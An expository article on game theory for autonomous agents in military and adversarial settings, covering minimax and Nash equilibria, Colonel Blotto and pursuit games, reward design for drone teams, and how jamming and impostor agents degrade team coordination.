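# Game theory for AI agents in adversarial and military settings: incentives, equilibria and the limits set by learning

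## Players, payoffs and equilibria in a contest

Game theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it, and military analysts took it up early because their results depend heavily on the enemy's choices. It applies to autonomous machines for the same reason. A military drone or a network-defence program often works in a contested setting, where an opponent adapts, deceives, or degrades the machines' sensing and communication. A machine will do badly there if it treats the enemy's movements the way it treats the weather. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, uses an old name, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, for the mistake of attributing another agent's deliberate choices to chance.

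In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and each player's payoff for every outcome. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that outcome, and it need not be money. *Game Theory in Defence Applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2022), a review of 29 papers, reports that defence analysts mostly base payoffs on the value of targets, the value of resources and the priority of objectives. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, and general-sum if it need not.

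### One guard, two sites

A defender has one guard and two sites to protect. Site A is worth 3 and site B is worth 1. Each night the defender posts the guard at one site, and the attacker strikes one without knowing where the guard is. If the attacked site is unguarded, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount; otherwise, the attacker gains nothing.

| Attacker's gain | Strikes A | Strikes B |
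|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at B | 3 | 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against the other players' given strategies. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker's best response is to strike B. The defender's best response to that is to move the guard to B, so the attacker should switch to A, and the defender should move the guard back. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching.

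So each side needs a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose the guard stands at A with probability p. A strike on A then earns 3(1 − p) on average, and a strike on B earns p. The attacker will choose the strike that earns more, so the defender picks p to make the larger payoff as small as possible. This happens when the two payoffs are equal, so 3(1 − p) = p and p = 3/4. Either strike then earns 3/4 on average.

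The attacker can do the same sum from the other side. If the attacker strikes A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by guarding A and 3q by guarding B. These are equal at q = 1/4, and the loss is again 3/4. The defender can hold the average loss down to 3/4, the attacker can push it up to 3/4, and neither can do better against a competent opponent. That number is the minimax value of the game:

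min over p of max{3(1 − p), p} = max over q of min{1 − q, 3q} = 3/4.

John von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the largest average gain one player can guarantee equals the smallest limit the other can guarantee on its average loss, provided both can randomise. If they cannot, the two amounts can differ. In this example, a defender restricted to fixed posts could guarantee only that it would lose no more than 1, while an attacker restricted to fixed targets could not guarantee any gain.

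Oddly, the attacker strikes the less valuable site, B, three nights in four. The guard leaves A open only one night in four, so a strike there earns 3 × 1/4 on average, the same as B earns at 1 × 3/4. This makes the attacker indifferent between the sites, but the attacker's odds are set by how the defender would react to them. If the attacker struck A half the time, the defender would do best to guard A every night, and the attacker's average gain would fall to 1/2. If the attacker struck A one night in ten, the defender would do best to guard B every night, and the gain would fall to 0.3. The attacker must strike A exactly one night in four for the defender to have nothing to gain by moving the guard. For sites worth a and b, the guard stands at A with probability a/(a + b), the attacker strikes A with probability b/(a + b), and the value is ab/(a + b). If A were worth 9 and B still 1, the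 attacker would strike A only one night in ten.

The two mixed strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, strategies x* are an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative x_i,

f_i(x_i*, x_−i*) ≥ f_i(x_i, x_−i*),

where f_i is player i's payoff and x_−i* stands for what everyone else is doing. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

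Randomizing does not by itself protect a defender. A defender who chooses which site to guard by tossing a fair coin each night loses 1.5 a night to an attacker who always strikes A, which is twice the value of the game. Always guarding A is completely predictable, but it loses at most 1 a night. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it than equilibrium play would. It is 3/4 for the coin toss, 1/4 for always guarding A, and zero for guarding A with probability 3/4.

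A good defence may also ignore some targets. If there is a third site, C, worth 1/2, the attacker won't strike it because either of the others already yields 3/4, so the defender never guards it. Ho and colleagues describe an attack-and-defence model by Bier and co-workers in which it is also better to leave some targets undefended and strengthen the important ones instead.

### When both can lose, and when the contest goes on

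In a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum one, an equilibrium can be worse for every player than some other outcome. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners choose separately whether to keep silent or testify. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to testify. It is stable because neither gains by switching alone, but both serve two years when they could have served one. The price of anarchy, a ratio used in designing rewards for teams, measures this kind of loss.

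Most contests also involve more than one choice. A Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as the "stochastic game", adds a state, such as where the forces are and what is still standing. The players' actions and the current state, sometimes with an element of chance, determine both the payoffs and the next state. Each player needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet.

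The two-site contest becomes a Markov game if the attacker comes on two successive nights, a successful strike destroys a site for good, and an attacker who meets the guard survives to return. The solution starts with the second night. If one site has already fallen, the guard stands at the other and the attacker gains nothing. If both still stand, the second night is the game already solved, worth 3/4 to the attacker, so a failed strike on the first night still leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 3/4. A successful first-night strike on B is therefore worth only 1/4 more than a failed one, and a successful strike on A is worth 2¼ more. With these margins in place of the sites' worths, the formula gives a probability of 9/10 that the guard should stand at A on the first night. The attacker's expected gain over both nights is 0.975.

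### Battlefields and pursuits

In 1921, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed what is now the oldest military game still in regular use. Two adversaries secretly divide a budget among several battlefields, and the larger allocation wins each one. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) lists later applications in marketing, elections, innovation contests and network security. Much of the early military work on the game took place at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Bellman, Blackwell and Lasalle had already applied game theory there to identifying friend and foe in *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe* (1949).

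Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, analyzed a game in which a colonel and an enemy divide their forces among hills of different value. For three hills and equal forces, their solution is geometric. The colonel draws a triangle whose side lengths are proportional to the hills' values, inscribes a circle in it, picks a random point on the surface of the hemisphere above that circle, and drops the point straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three pieces, whose areas give the shares of the force sent to the hills. The fraction of the force sent to any one hill is then equally likely to be anything from zero to twice that hill's share of the total value, and no enemy plan beats this strategy on average. If one hill is worth so much that no such triangle exists, the colonel sends the whole force there.

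Pursuit was the other early subject. Rufus Isaacs joined RAND in 1948 and sketched the theory of zero-sum pursuit and evasion in a November 1951 paper, as *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* recounts. In a differential game, the players steer continuously, subject to equations of motion, instead of taking turns. Isaacs wanted to know how a missile should chase an aircraft that dodges as well as it can. According to *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, the US Navy later used this work in its doctrine on how a surface ship should manoeuvre to keep a submarine under surveillance. If the submarine departs from its equilibrium course, the ship can hold contact for at least as long as it could have otherwise.

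By the 1960s, enthusiasm for game theory at RAND had cooled. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, gave two reasons. Games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, even with the most powerful computers of the day. Also, wars are generally not zero-sum outside tactical engagements, since both sides can lose disastrously, and the theory of non-zero-sum games seemed to require enemies to cooperate.

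Computing power has considerably eased the first of these problems. The papers that Ho and colleagues reviewed mostly cover sensing, tracking, large sensor networks, resource allocation and weapons control. In one, battery-powered ground sensors play a game that determines which of them should switch on as an intruder passes. Researchers also still use Colonel Blotto games. *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation*, a RAND study for the US defence research agency DARPA, used them to examine whether a force gains by splitting into smaller units. When units dropped out at random, splitting made a force more robust if resources were scarce, but not if they were plentiful.

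### Predicting, prescribing, designing

Analysts use equilibria to predict what the players will do, to advise one player on a safe strategy, or to choose rules and rewards that lead the players to a desirable outcome. These uses need different assumptions, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Prediction requires the most of the players. They must have the payoffs the analyst wrote down, understand the game, and either reason their way to best responses or adapt for long enough to find them. People meet these conditions only some of the time. *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports experiments in which people played a series of games once each. In every game, behaviour matched the equilibrium well under one set of payoffs but departed from it substantially when the payoffs were changed.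 The prediction that an attacker will visit site A *less* often once its worth rises to 9 may fail in the same way.

A game can also have several equilibria. Two vehicles that meet in a narrow channel are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right, and the equilibrium condition does not determine which they will choose. *Statics and Dynamics of Selfish Interactions in Distributed Service Systems* makes the general point that analysts then need an account of how the players reach an equilibrium, and that different accounts predict different equilibria.

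Game-theoretic predictions are hard to check against historical battles, because the analyst has to know what the commanders knew. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) analysed two battle decisions of the Second World War. According to a later note, *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, facts that came out long afterwards were relevant to the core of that paper.

Prescription needs much less, at least in two-player zero-sum games. The defender who guards A with probability 3/4 loses 3/4 a night on average to a brilliant attacker, a stupid one, or one who wants something else altogether. Dalkey recalled that this was what made the theory so attractive to military analysts: a player could even announce the strategy in advance at no cost. (The player announces the odds, of course, and keeps each night's draw secret. Fixing a strategy first and letting the opponent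 respond to it is called Stackelberg commitment.)

Haywood noticed that American doctrine already required this caution, since commanders had to plan against what the enemy could do. Planning against what the enemy intends to do can give a better result, but it carries a risk, which a commander can use the theory to calculate. If intelligence reports that the attacker strikes A half the time, guarding A every night cuts the expected loss from 3/4 to 1/2. If the report is wrong, the loss can rise to 1.

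The guarantee holds only if the defender's own losses are right and the list of actions is complete. A defender who forgot a third site worth 2 would lose 2 every night. The guarantee also does not carry over to general-sum games or to games with three or more players, where an equilibrium strategy may do very badly if the other players do not follow the same equilibrium. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps left will hit an oncoming driver who keeps right.

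Design starts from the desired outcome and works back to the rules. Adding two years to the sentence of any prisoner who testifies makes silence the better choice whatever the other prisoner does. This works only if the prisoners care about years in prison and respond to them, so design relies on most of the assumptions that prediction does. It needs fewer when it rests on a minimax guarantee. Suppose the defender of the two sites can move half a unit of value somewhere safe. Taking it from A lowers the value of the game from 3/4 to 5/7. Taking it from B, the site that looks less important, lowers the value to 3/7, and that bound holds against any attacker.

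All three jobs depend on having the right payoffs, and small changes to them can reverse a conclusion. Dalkey began with a crude table for nuclear war in which each side could aim at the other's weapons or at its cities and industry. If all catastrophes count the same, aiming at cities is never worse and sometimes better, and the result is mutual destruction. Dalkey then assumed that each side grows increasingly reluctant to accept further damage as it nears a critical level. The new game had an equilibrium in which both sides sent 0.375 of their forces against weapons and neither suffered critical damage. Dalkey thought this payoff function was probably a vast oversimplification too.

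### Agents that nobody wrote down

The designer of a hand-specified agent writes down its payoffs and decision rule. If the rule is "guard A with probability 3/4, drawing afresh each night", anyone can calculate the agent's exploitability on paper. A learned agent gets its policy from training. Its designer supplies a reward, the signal that training teaches the agent to increase, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the reward goes up. Nobody can read the policy from those numbers as they could from a formula, so the agent's behaviour has to be measured.

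Measuring how often a guard stands at each site doesn't show whether an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a trained guard has stood at A on exactly three nights in four over a long trial, which is the right frequency. If it followed a fixed rotation of A, A, A, B, an attacker who spots the pattern can strike B on the first three nights and A on the fourth, collecting an average of 1.5 a night, as much as against the coin-tossing guard.

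The reward may also differ from the payoff the designer intended. A guard that earns a point for every interception, training against an attacker who strikes B three nights in four, will learn to stand at B and leave the valuable site unguarded. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, does not reliably fix such weaknesses. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* cites fairly simple games, mixing conflict and cooperation, in which self-play fails to find an equilibrium. Language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions from a written description of the situation, resemble the textbook player even less. Often they have not been trained on the game in question, and the payoffs appear only as words in the description.

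Four kinds of evidence bear on how such agents fare. Mathematical results apply to every agent that meets their premises, but don't establish whether a given agent does. For equilibria computed in simulators, researchers can calculate or at least estimate exploitability under the simulator's rules and payoffs. Controlled experiments on trained agents and language models show what particular agents did against particular opponents. One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but a run of failed attacks is little evidence that an agent is secure. Systems in the field meet real adversaries, but seldom with a comparison group. Dalkey faced a similar lack of field evidence in 1964. Real engagements were "much too rare" to serve as tests and the results of manoeuvres were usually ambiguous, so Dalkey treated the conclusions of game theory as hypotheses and looked to detailed simulation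 for further support, but warned against mistaking the simulation for reality.

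## Theory: rewards that make separate agents work as a team

Designers of robot teams apply game theory to vehicles with no conflict of interest, such as a group of drones on one mission. Somebody still has to decide which drone does what. A central controller would need to communicate with every drone, and an opponent can jam its radio links or destroy it. The alternative is to let each drone choose for itself. In utility design, the designer gives each drone its own reward, chosen so that the group does well when every drone pursues only that reward. This is like setting the sentences in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the designer knows what the players care about.

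### Paying a vehicle for the difference it makes

In 2007, Arslan, Marden and Shamma applied this idea to vehicles that must distribute themselves over a set of targets. In their method, the designer first chooses rewards that depend on each vehicle's own surroundings but are aligned with the group's objective, and then a negotiation rule by which the vehicles revise their choices. In simulations, the vehicles consistently reached near-optimal assignments if the rewards were well designed.

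Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, give a simple version of the problem. Target t has value v_t, and each vehicle sent there succeeds with probability p. If n_t vehicles go to target t, the group can expect to gain

W = Σ_t v_t (1 − (1 − p)^n_t).

Suppose two vehicles can attack two targets, worth 10 and 6, and each vehicle destroys the target it attacks with probability p = 1/2. If the vehicles split up, the expected total is 5 + 3 = 8. If both attack the more valuable target, it is 10 × 3/4 = 7.5. A naive reward would give each vehicle the expected value of its own attack, which is 5 at the more valuable target and 3 at the other. Both vehicles would then choose the more valuable target, and the expected total would be 0.5 lower than if they had split up.

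The marginal-contribution reward pays a vehicle the difference its presence makes to the group:

U_i = W(with i) − W(without i).

A second vehicle at the larger target adds only 2.5, because half the time the first one would have succeeded anyway. At the smaller target it adds 3, so it goes there. In general, each of j vehicles at a target receives a reward of v_t p(1 − p)^(j−1), which it can calculate if it knows which other vehicles are going to the targets within its reach. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (Smyrnakis and Leslie, 2011) uses an older name for the same kind of reward, "wonderful life utility", after the film in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.

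The reward works because of a cancellation. Suppose vehicle i switches from an old target to a new one while all the others stay where they are. Its reward changes by

[W(i at new) − W(without i)] − [W(i at old) − W(without i)]

= W(i at new) − W(i at old).

W(without i) does not depend on what vehicle i does, so when one vehicle alone changes its choice, its reward and the group's result, W, change by the same amount. This makes the game a potential game, with W as the potential function. If the vehicles take turns improving their rewards, W rises with each change. There are finitely many assignments, so the process must stop, and it stops at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no vehicle randomises. The best possible assignment is also an equilibrium, since no change can raise W from there.

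A designer could instead divide the expected gain at each target equally among the vehicles that go there. With this equal-share reward, two vehicles at the larger target earn 3.75 each, more than the 3 available at the smaller one. Both therefore stay, and the better assignment is no longer an equilibrium. The game still has a potential function, but it differs from W, so a move that raises a vehicle's own reward may not raise W. For interchangeable vehicles, however, equal shares coincide with the Shapley value, a standard way to divide what a group earns. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, describe the Shapley value as a promising basis for rewards because the resulting games often have pure equilibria that are nearly optimal.

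### How bad an equilibrium can be

Agents that improve their choices one at a time can get stuck at a result below the team's best. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* with two vehicles that never miss. The first can reach targets worth 1 and 1.1, and the second can reach the target worth 1.1 and another worth 0.1. Under the marginal-contribution reward, the first vehicle takes the target worth 1.1. The second would add nothing there, so it takes the one worth 0.1. The group gets 1.2, and neither vehicle can increase its reward by switching targets alone. The group would get 2.1 if the first vehicle took the target worth 1 and the second took the one worth 1.1.

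The price of anarchy expresses the loss as a ratio:

PoA = (W at the worst equilibrium) / (W at the best assignment).

A value of 1 is perfect. Designers usually don't know in advance what the targets will be or which vehicle will reach which, so they look for a figure that holds even for the worst game in a class. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that this figure is at least 1/2 for submodular objectives. An objective is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a vehicle never adds more to a group than it would to part of that group. The target problem has this property, since each extra vehicle at a target adds less than the one before.

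The proof starts from any equilibrium, with total value W, and adds a duplicate of every vehicle where that vehicle would go in the best assignment. The enlarged group is worth at least as much as the best assignment. Because of diminishing returns, the duplicate of vehicle i adds no more than vehicle i would have added by moving there. At an equilibrium, this is no more than U_i, what vehicle i adds where it already is. So the best assignment is worth at most W + ΣU_i. Diminishing returns also mean that the U_i add up to no more than W, so the best assignment is worth at most 2W.

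The same argument applies to equal shares, because under diminishing returns an equal share is at least as large as the marginal contribution, and the shares add up to exactly W. In the example with the 1.1 target, equal shares do better than marginal contributions. The second vehicle joins the first because it earns 0.55 there instead of 0.1. This cuts the first vehicle's reward to 0.55 as well, so it moves to the target worth 1, and the group's total rises to 2.1. Konda and colleagues avoid the poor outcome in much the same way, with a reward that still gives an agent something for choosing a target that another has already chosen.

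Rewards can therefore beat 1/2 if they depart from the group's objective in the right way. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, showed how to compute rewards with a guarantee of 1 − c/e, where e ≈ 2.718 and c, the curvature, measures how sharply returns diminish:

c = 1 − (what the last vehicle adds) / (what the first vehicle adds).

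For the two vehicles with p = 1/2, the second adds half as much as the first, so c = 1/2 and the guarantee is about 0.82. Since c is at most 1, the guarantee is always at least about 0.63. No known fast algorithm run by a central controller has a better worst-case guarantee for these problems, so letting the vehicles decide for themselves need not weaken the guarantee.

### Letting agents make mistakes

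A vehicle stuck at a poor equilibrium can leave it only by accepting a lower reward for a while. Log-linear learning, a rule that appears throughout this research, makes such mistakes possible. At each step, one agent drawn at random reconsiders its choice while the others repeat theirs. It picks action a_i with probability

Pr(a_i) = exp(U_i(a_i, a_−i)/τ) / Σ_b exp(U_i(b, a_−i)/τ),

where a_−i stands for the other agents' current choices and the sum runs over all the actions b open to it. The number τ is the temperature. At a very high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and at a temperature near zero it almost always picks a best response. Take the two vehicles that have both gone to the target worth 10. The one that reconsiders compares 2.5 for staying with 3 for leaving. It leaves with probability 0.62 if τ = 1, and 0.993 if τ = 0.1.

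With the marginal-contribution reward, the long-run share of time the group spends in each assignment a is proportional to exp(W(a)/τ). At τ = 0.1, the group spends 148 times as long in either of the two split assignments as with both vehicles on the larger target. As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the group spends nearly all its time in the best assignments, so in the long run it does much better than the guarantee of 1/2. But it can take a long time to reach them. In the trap with the 1.1 target, a vehicle must accept a reward 0.1 lower to leave, and at τ = 0.01 it does so about once in 22,000 opportunities.

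Fictitious play is an alternative to log-linear learning. Each agent tracks how often the others have chosen each action and plays its best response to those frequencies. This too converges to equilibrium in potential games, but often slowly, because old observations count as much as new ones. Smyrnakis and Leslie tested a version that discounts old observations when the others' behaviour seems to be changing. It converged as fast as the usual variants or faster, including on a vehicle-target problem.

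### When an opponent jams the radio

Both the rewards and the learning rules require an agent to know what the others have chosen. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can prevent this. In the standard model, a jammed agent is "blind" and behaves as if the agents it cannot observe were not there. Its marginal contribution is then the value of whatever it picks.

Suppose ten vehicles can all reach one shared target worth 1, and each can also reach a private target worth 0.99. No vehicle ever misses. With the radio working, one vehicle takes the shared target, the others would add nothing there, and they go to their private ones. The group gets 1 + 9 × 0.99 = 9.91. When all ten are blind, each compares 1 with 0.99 and goes to the shared target, so the group gets 1, about a tenth of what was possible. With n vehicles and private targets worth 1 − δ, the ratio is

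1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ)),

which approaches 1/n as δ shrinks. David Grimsman and co-workers proved in 2020 that this is as bad as it gets: with every agent blind, the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/n. With only k blind agents in a larger group it falls to 1/(k + 1).

These bad outcomes depend on near-ties in target value. If each private target were worth just over 1 instead of 0.99, a total change of about 0.1, all ten blind vehicles would go to their private targets and do as well as possible. Seaton and Brown (2021) proved a general version of this result in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*. Suppose no target is initially worth more than 1, and let D be the smallest total increase in target values that would make some optimal assignment an equilibrium. Then the price of anarchy with k blind agents is at least 1/(1 + k − D), up to a ceiling of 1/2. So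 a game with a very bad equilibrium is always close to one with an excellent equilibrium. This is reassuring if the targets were placed by chance, but an opponent who can place decoys could create near-ties on purpose.

A little randomness also helps most when targets are nearly tied, since a blind agent loses almost nothing by taking the slightly worse one. If the ten blind vehicles use log-linear learning at temperature τ = 0.1, each goes to its private target with probability 0.475, and the group averages about 58 per cent of the best result. Seaton and Brown simulated a harder version, in which every agent could also choose among three worthless targets. As the temperature increased, the average rose from about 0.09 of the optimum to a peak of 0.46, then fell as agents chose the worthless targets more often.

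### Rewards for a broken network

Jamming may break some links between agents and leave others working, and some agents may hear others without being heard. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) shows how to compute the best possible rewards, and the guarantee they provide, for any pattern of who can observe whom. The method solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

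For coverage problems, in which a second vehicle at a target adds nothing, the best guarantee with full communication is about 0.63. Losing a single link lowers it to at most 1/2, whatever the group's size or the reward design. In an example with two vehicles, the first cannot observe the second and can reach a target worth 1 and another worth 0.99. The second can reach only the target worth 1. Both targets look unoccupied to the first vehicle, so it goes to the more valuable one, where the second already is, and the two cover a total value of 1 instead of 1.99. No reward based on a target's value and the number of vehicles in view can prevent this.

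The marginal-contribution reward still guarantees 1/2 after further links are lost, as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. If κ agents observe nobody, the ceiling drops to 1/(1 + κ), or 1/n if that is larger, and the marginal-contribution reward attains it when the rest of the group can observe at least one of them. The guarantee is much higher when agents keep contact within their groups than when they are isolated. In a three-group network that Singh and Brown consider, one group observes only itself, another observes itself and the first, and the third has no contact with the other two. The marginal-contribution guarantee there lies between 1/3 and 1/2 however many vehicles each group contains, whereas the ceiling for three hundred vehicles that cannot observe one another is 1/300.

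The results are quite different for supermodular objectives, which have increasing returns. A heavily defended site might be an example, if each extra attacker makes the others more effective. Suppose a target of value v is worth v·w(j) when j vehicles choose it, where w(1) = 1 and each vehicle adds at least as much as the one before. Singh and Brown proved that the best possible guarantee is n/w(n) on every network, and that rewards that don't depend on the other agents attain it.

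An example shows why no reward of this kind does better. Each of n vehicles has a private target worth 1, and all of them can reach a shared target also worth 1. If every vehicle stays at its private target, the group gets n. If they all go to the shared target, the group gets w(n), which is the optimum. No vehicle gains by moving first, because a lone vehicle earns the same at either target. Communication doesn't help, because no vehicle is at the shared target for the others to observe. The vehicles therefore stay at n/w(n) of the optimum.

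Vehicles that ignore each other never do worse than this. Each picks the most valuable target it can reach. If other vehicles join it there, its choice can only become more valuable, by a factor of at most w(n)/n. The best assignment is therefore worth at most w(n)/n times as much as theirs.

Jamming therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, but the guarantee can be weak. If a site's value grows with the square of the number of attackers, ten vehicles are guaranteed only a tenth of the optimum. Equal shares give the same guarantee under full communication. These guarantees describe the worst case, and vehicles that can communicate may still do better on a particular mission.

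For cases between the coverage problem and constant returns, Singh and Brown used computation. They let the value of a target grow as j^d, with d between 0 and 1, and found that rewards designed for full communication stay nearly optimal when some agents go blind. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) had seen the same pattern in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*. At d = 0.75, the guarantee in the computed cases stayed above 1/2 even with every agent blind, because putting several agents on one target is less wasteful than in the coverage problem. A designer may therefore not need to predict which links an opponent will cut. But this evidence is numerical and covers only networks of normal, blind and isolated agents. The coverage guarantees also all concern pure equilibria, which games on some irregular networks may not have.

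### One temperature for both conditions

An operator may not be able to reprogram a group of agents once jamming starts. Rules that randomise using only the targets' values can secure about 63 per cent of the optimum without communication, but they do no better when communication works. In *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) asked whether agents that use log-linear learning and the marginal-contribution reward can do well both with and without communication at a single temperature.

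Their positive theorem covers coverage problems in which each agent picks one target. For any such game and any tolerance η > 0, some temperature gives a long-run average of at least 1 − η times the optimum when communication works, and more than zero when every agent is blind. The proof uses the fact that a low enough temperature concentrates play on the best assignments when agents can communicate, while any temperature above zero gives every assignment some chance when they can't, including the best one.

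A guarantee of "more than zero" is weak, since blind agents that always follow their best guess already get at least 1/n of the optimum. The numerical example is more informative. A hundred agents can reach a central target worth 1, and one of them can reach nothing else. Each of the other 99 also has a private target worth 0.75, another worth 0.25, and 25 that are nearly worthless. At a temperature of 0.107, the group loses only 3 per cent of the optimum when communication works. When communication fails, the log-linear formula gives about 10 per cent of the optimum, compared with 1.3 per cent for blind agents that don't randomise. Randomising therefore improves the jammed group's result nearly eightfold in exchange for a small loss when communication works, but the jammed group still loses about nine-tenths of the value.

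Hill and colleagues also proved that for any rule for setting the temperature, and any performance floor, however low, there is a game in which the jammed group falls below that floor. The proof adds more and more nearly worthless targets to the example. If the temperature stays high, blind agents spend almost all their time on these targets because there are so many. They crowd onto the central target instead if the temperature falls as targets are added. This crowding happens even when the temperature falls only slowly, with the logarithm of the number of options. The practical lesson is to keep each agent's list of options short.

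### An impostor among the agents

An opponent can also pose as members of the team. Some team decisions require agreement, such as which of two search patterns to follow, so each agent has good reason to copy its neighbours. *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies agents on a network that each choose x or y. An agent earns 1 + α from each neighbour if both choose x, where α is positive, 1 if both choose y, and nothing if they differ. Everyone choosing x and everyone choosing y are both equilibria, but x earns agents more, and log-linear learning at a low temperature eventually leads everyone to choose it. The opponent then adds impostors, each of which poses as a neighbour of one agent and always chooses y.

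The potential function shows how many impostors it takes. Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, write one that, apart from a small cost they attach to playing y, is

(1 + α) × (links with x at both ends) + (links with y at both ends) + (impostors whose neighbour plays y).

A ring of n agents has n links. With k impostors, the group scores n(1 + α) if everyone is on x and n + k if everyone is on y, so it ends up on y if k is greater than αn. If x is 25 per cent better than y, three impostors spread evenly around a ring of ten are enough.

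An impostor that keeps moving is more dangerous. Brown and colleagues proved that a single impostor that attaches itself to a random agent at each step can bring a ring of any size to y whenever α is less than 1/2. The threshold depends on how much reward agents give up when they make mistakes, because at low temperatures the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with that amount. If everyone starts on x, an agent with the impostor beside it gives up 2(1 + α) − 1 = 1 + 2α by trying y. After that, an agent next to the patch of y earns 2 by joining it while the impostor is visiting, against 1 + α for staying on x, so y spreads without further mistakes. If everyone is on y, the first agent to return to x gives up 2 when the impostor is elsewhere, and x then also spreads without further mistakes. The group ends up on y if agents give up less reward by leaving x than by leaving y, which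 requires 1 + 2α < 2, or α < 1/2.

Adding more random impostors, up to one fewer than the number of agents, doesn't change this threshold, though it probably speeds up the takeover. Impostors that move in response to what the agents are doing are more harmful, and three of them can bring a ring of ten agents to y even if α is 0.89.

A group playing y gets 1/(1 + α) of the best result, so with α = 0.25 it loses a fifth. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) shows that, on a ring, an opponent that can move its impostors but doesn't know the network cannot cause a larger loss than this. An opponent that knows the network can do more harm by stabilising stretches of x and y that clash where they meet. In the paper's case with α = 1/2, an opponent able to influence fewer than half the agents gained more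 from moving its impostors than from knowing the network, while a stronger opponent gained more from the knowledge. Extra links protect the group. If every agent is linked to its K nearest neighbours on each side and α is at least 1/K, an opponent that doesn't know the network can do no harm. For α = 0.25, four neighbours on each side are enough.

A designer could also program the agents to value x more than it is worth. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019) calculates the losses that can result. Suppose the true α is 0.5 and the opponent attaches one impostor to every agent. If the agents use the true value, the group can lose up to two-thirds of the best result. If they use any value above 1.5, it loses nothing. But the opponent may instead capture some agents and force them to play y permanently. Their neighbours should then switch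 to y too, but agents that overvalue x may refuse. The true value is a perfect defence against capture, whereas with a value just above 1.5 the group could lose up to 40 per cent. Drawing the value at random improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

The opponent's aim also matters. Collins and Brown compared an opponent that wants to do as much damage as possible with one that wants as many agents as possible on y. A network planned for the first kind was nearly optimal against the second when the opponent was weak, but fell well short of optimal when the opponent was moderately strong.

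### What the guarantees assume

The designer needs accurate estimates of each vehicle's chance of success. If a vehicle overestimates its chance, the reward it computes is not its true contribution, and W is no longer the potential function of the game it is playing. The jamming results assume that a blind agent treats the others as absent. An agent that knew it was jammed could instead follow a plan made beforehand, such as acting on a random signal that the team had agreed to share.

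Konda and colleagues note that agents may need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, by which point the targets may have moved. They studied agents that take turns choosing a best response. When returns diminish most sharply, the best guarantee after one round is 1/2, and no fixed number of further rounds improves it, although the guarantee at equilibrium can be as high as 0.63. Rewards tuned for that higher figure can perform arbitrarily badly before the agents reach equilibrium, so the choice of rewards should depend on whether the designer expects the agents to have enough time to get there.

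Most importantly, every result here assumes that agents optimise exactly the reward assigned to them, by a rule the designer knows. A hand-specified agent can meet this condition, but an opponent can then use the same formulas to calculate how many impostors to send. A learned agent may have been trained on the marginal-contribution reward and still not pursue it in the field. The cancellation that makes W a potential function then no longer applies.

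## Theory: randomising and committing against an opponent who watches

In the zero-sum contest over two sites, the defender loses nothing by announcing the probability that it will guard each site. In a general-sum game, a player can gain from being watched, because its choice of probabilities can influence what the opponent does. Much of the theory of patrols and inspections builds on this by treating a patrol as a Stackelberg commitment, in which the defender fixes a random schedule and the attacker learns the probabilities by watching, then picks a target.

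### The security game

In a security game, a defender has too few guards, boats or inspection teams for the targets it must protect. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, gives a general form. If the attacker strikes target i, the defender gets r_i if a guard covers it and a smaller amount, c_i, if none does. The attacker has two payoffs of its own for each target, and prefers to find it uncovered. If the schedule covers target i with probability x_i, a strike there gives the defender an average of

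x_i r_i + (1 − x_i) c_i.

The game need not be zero-sum. An attacker may want the publicity from a target that the defender would hardly miss.

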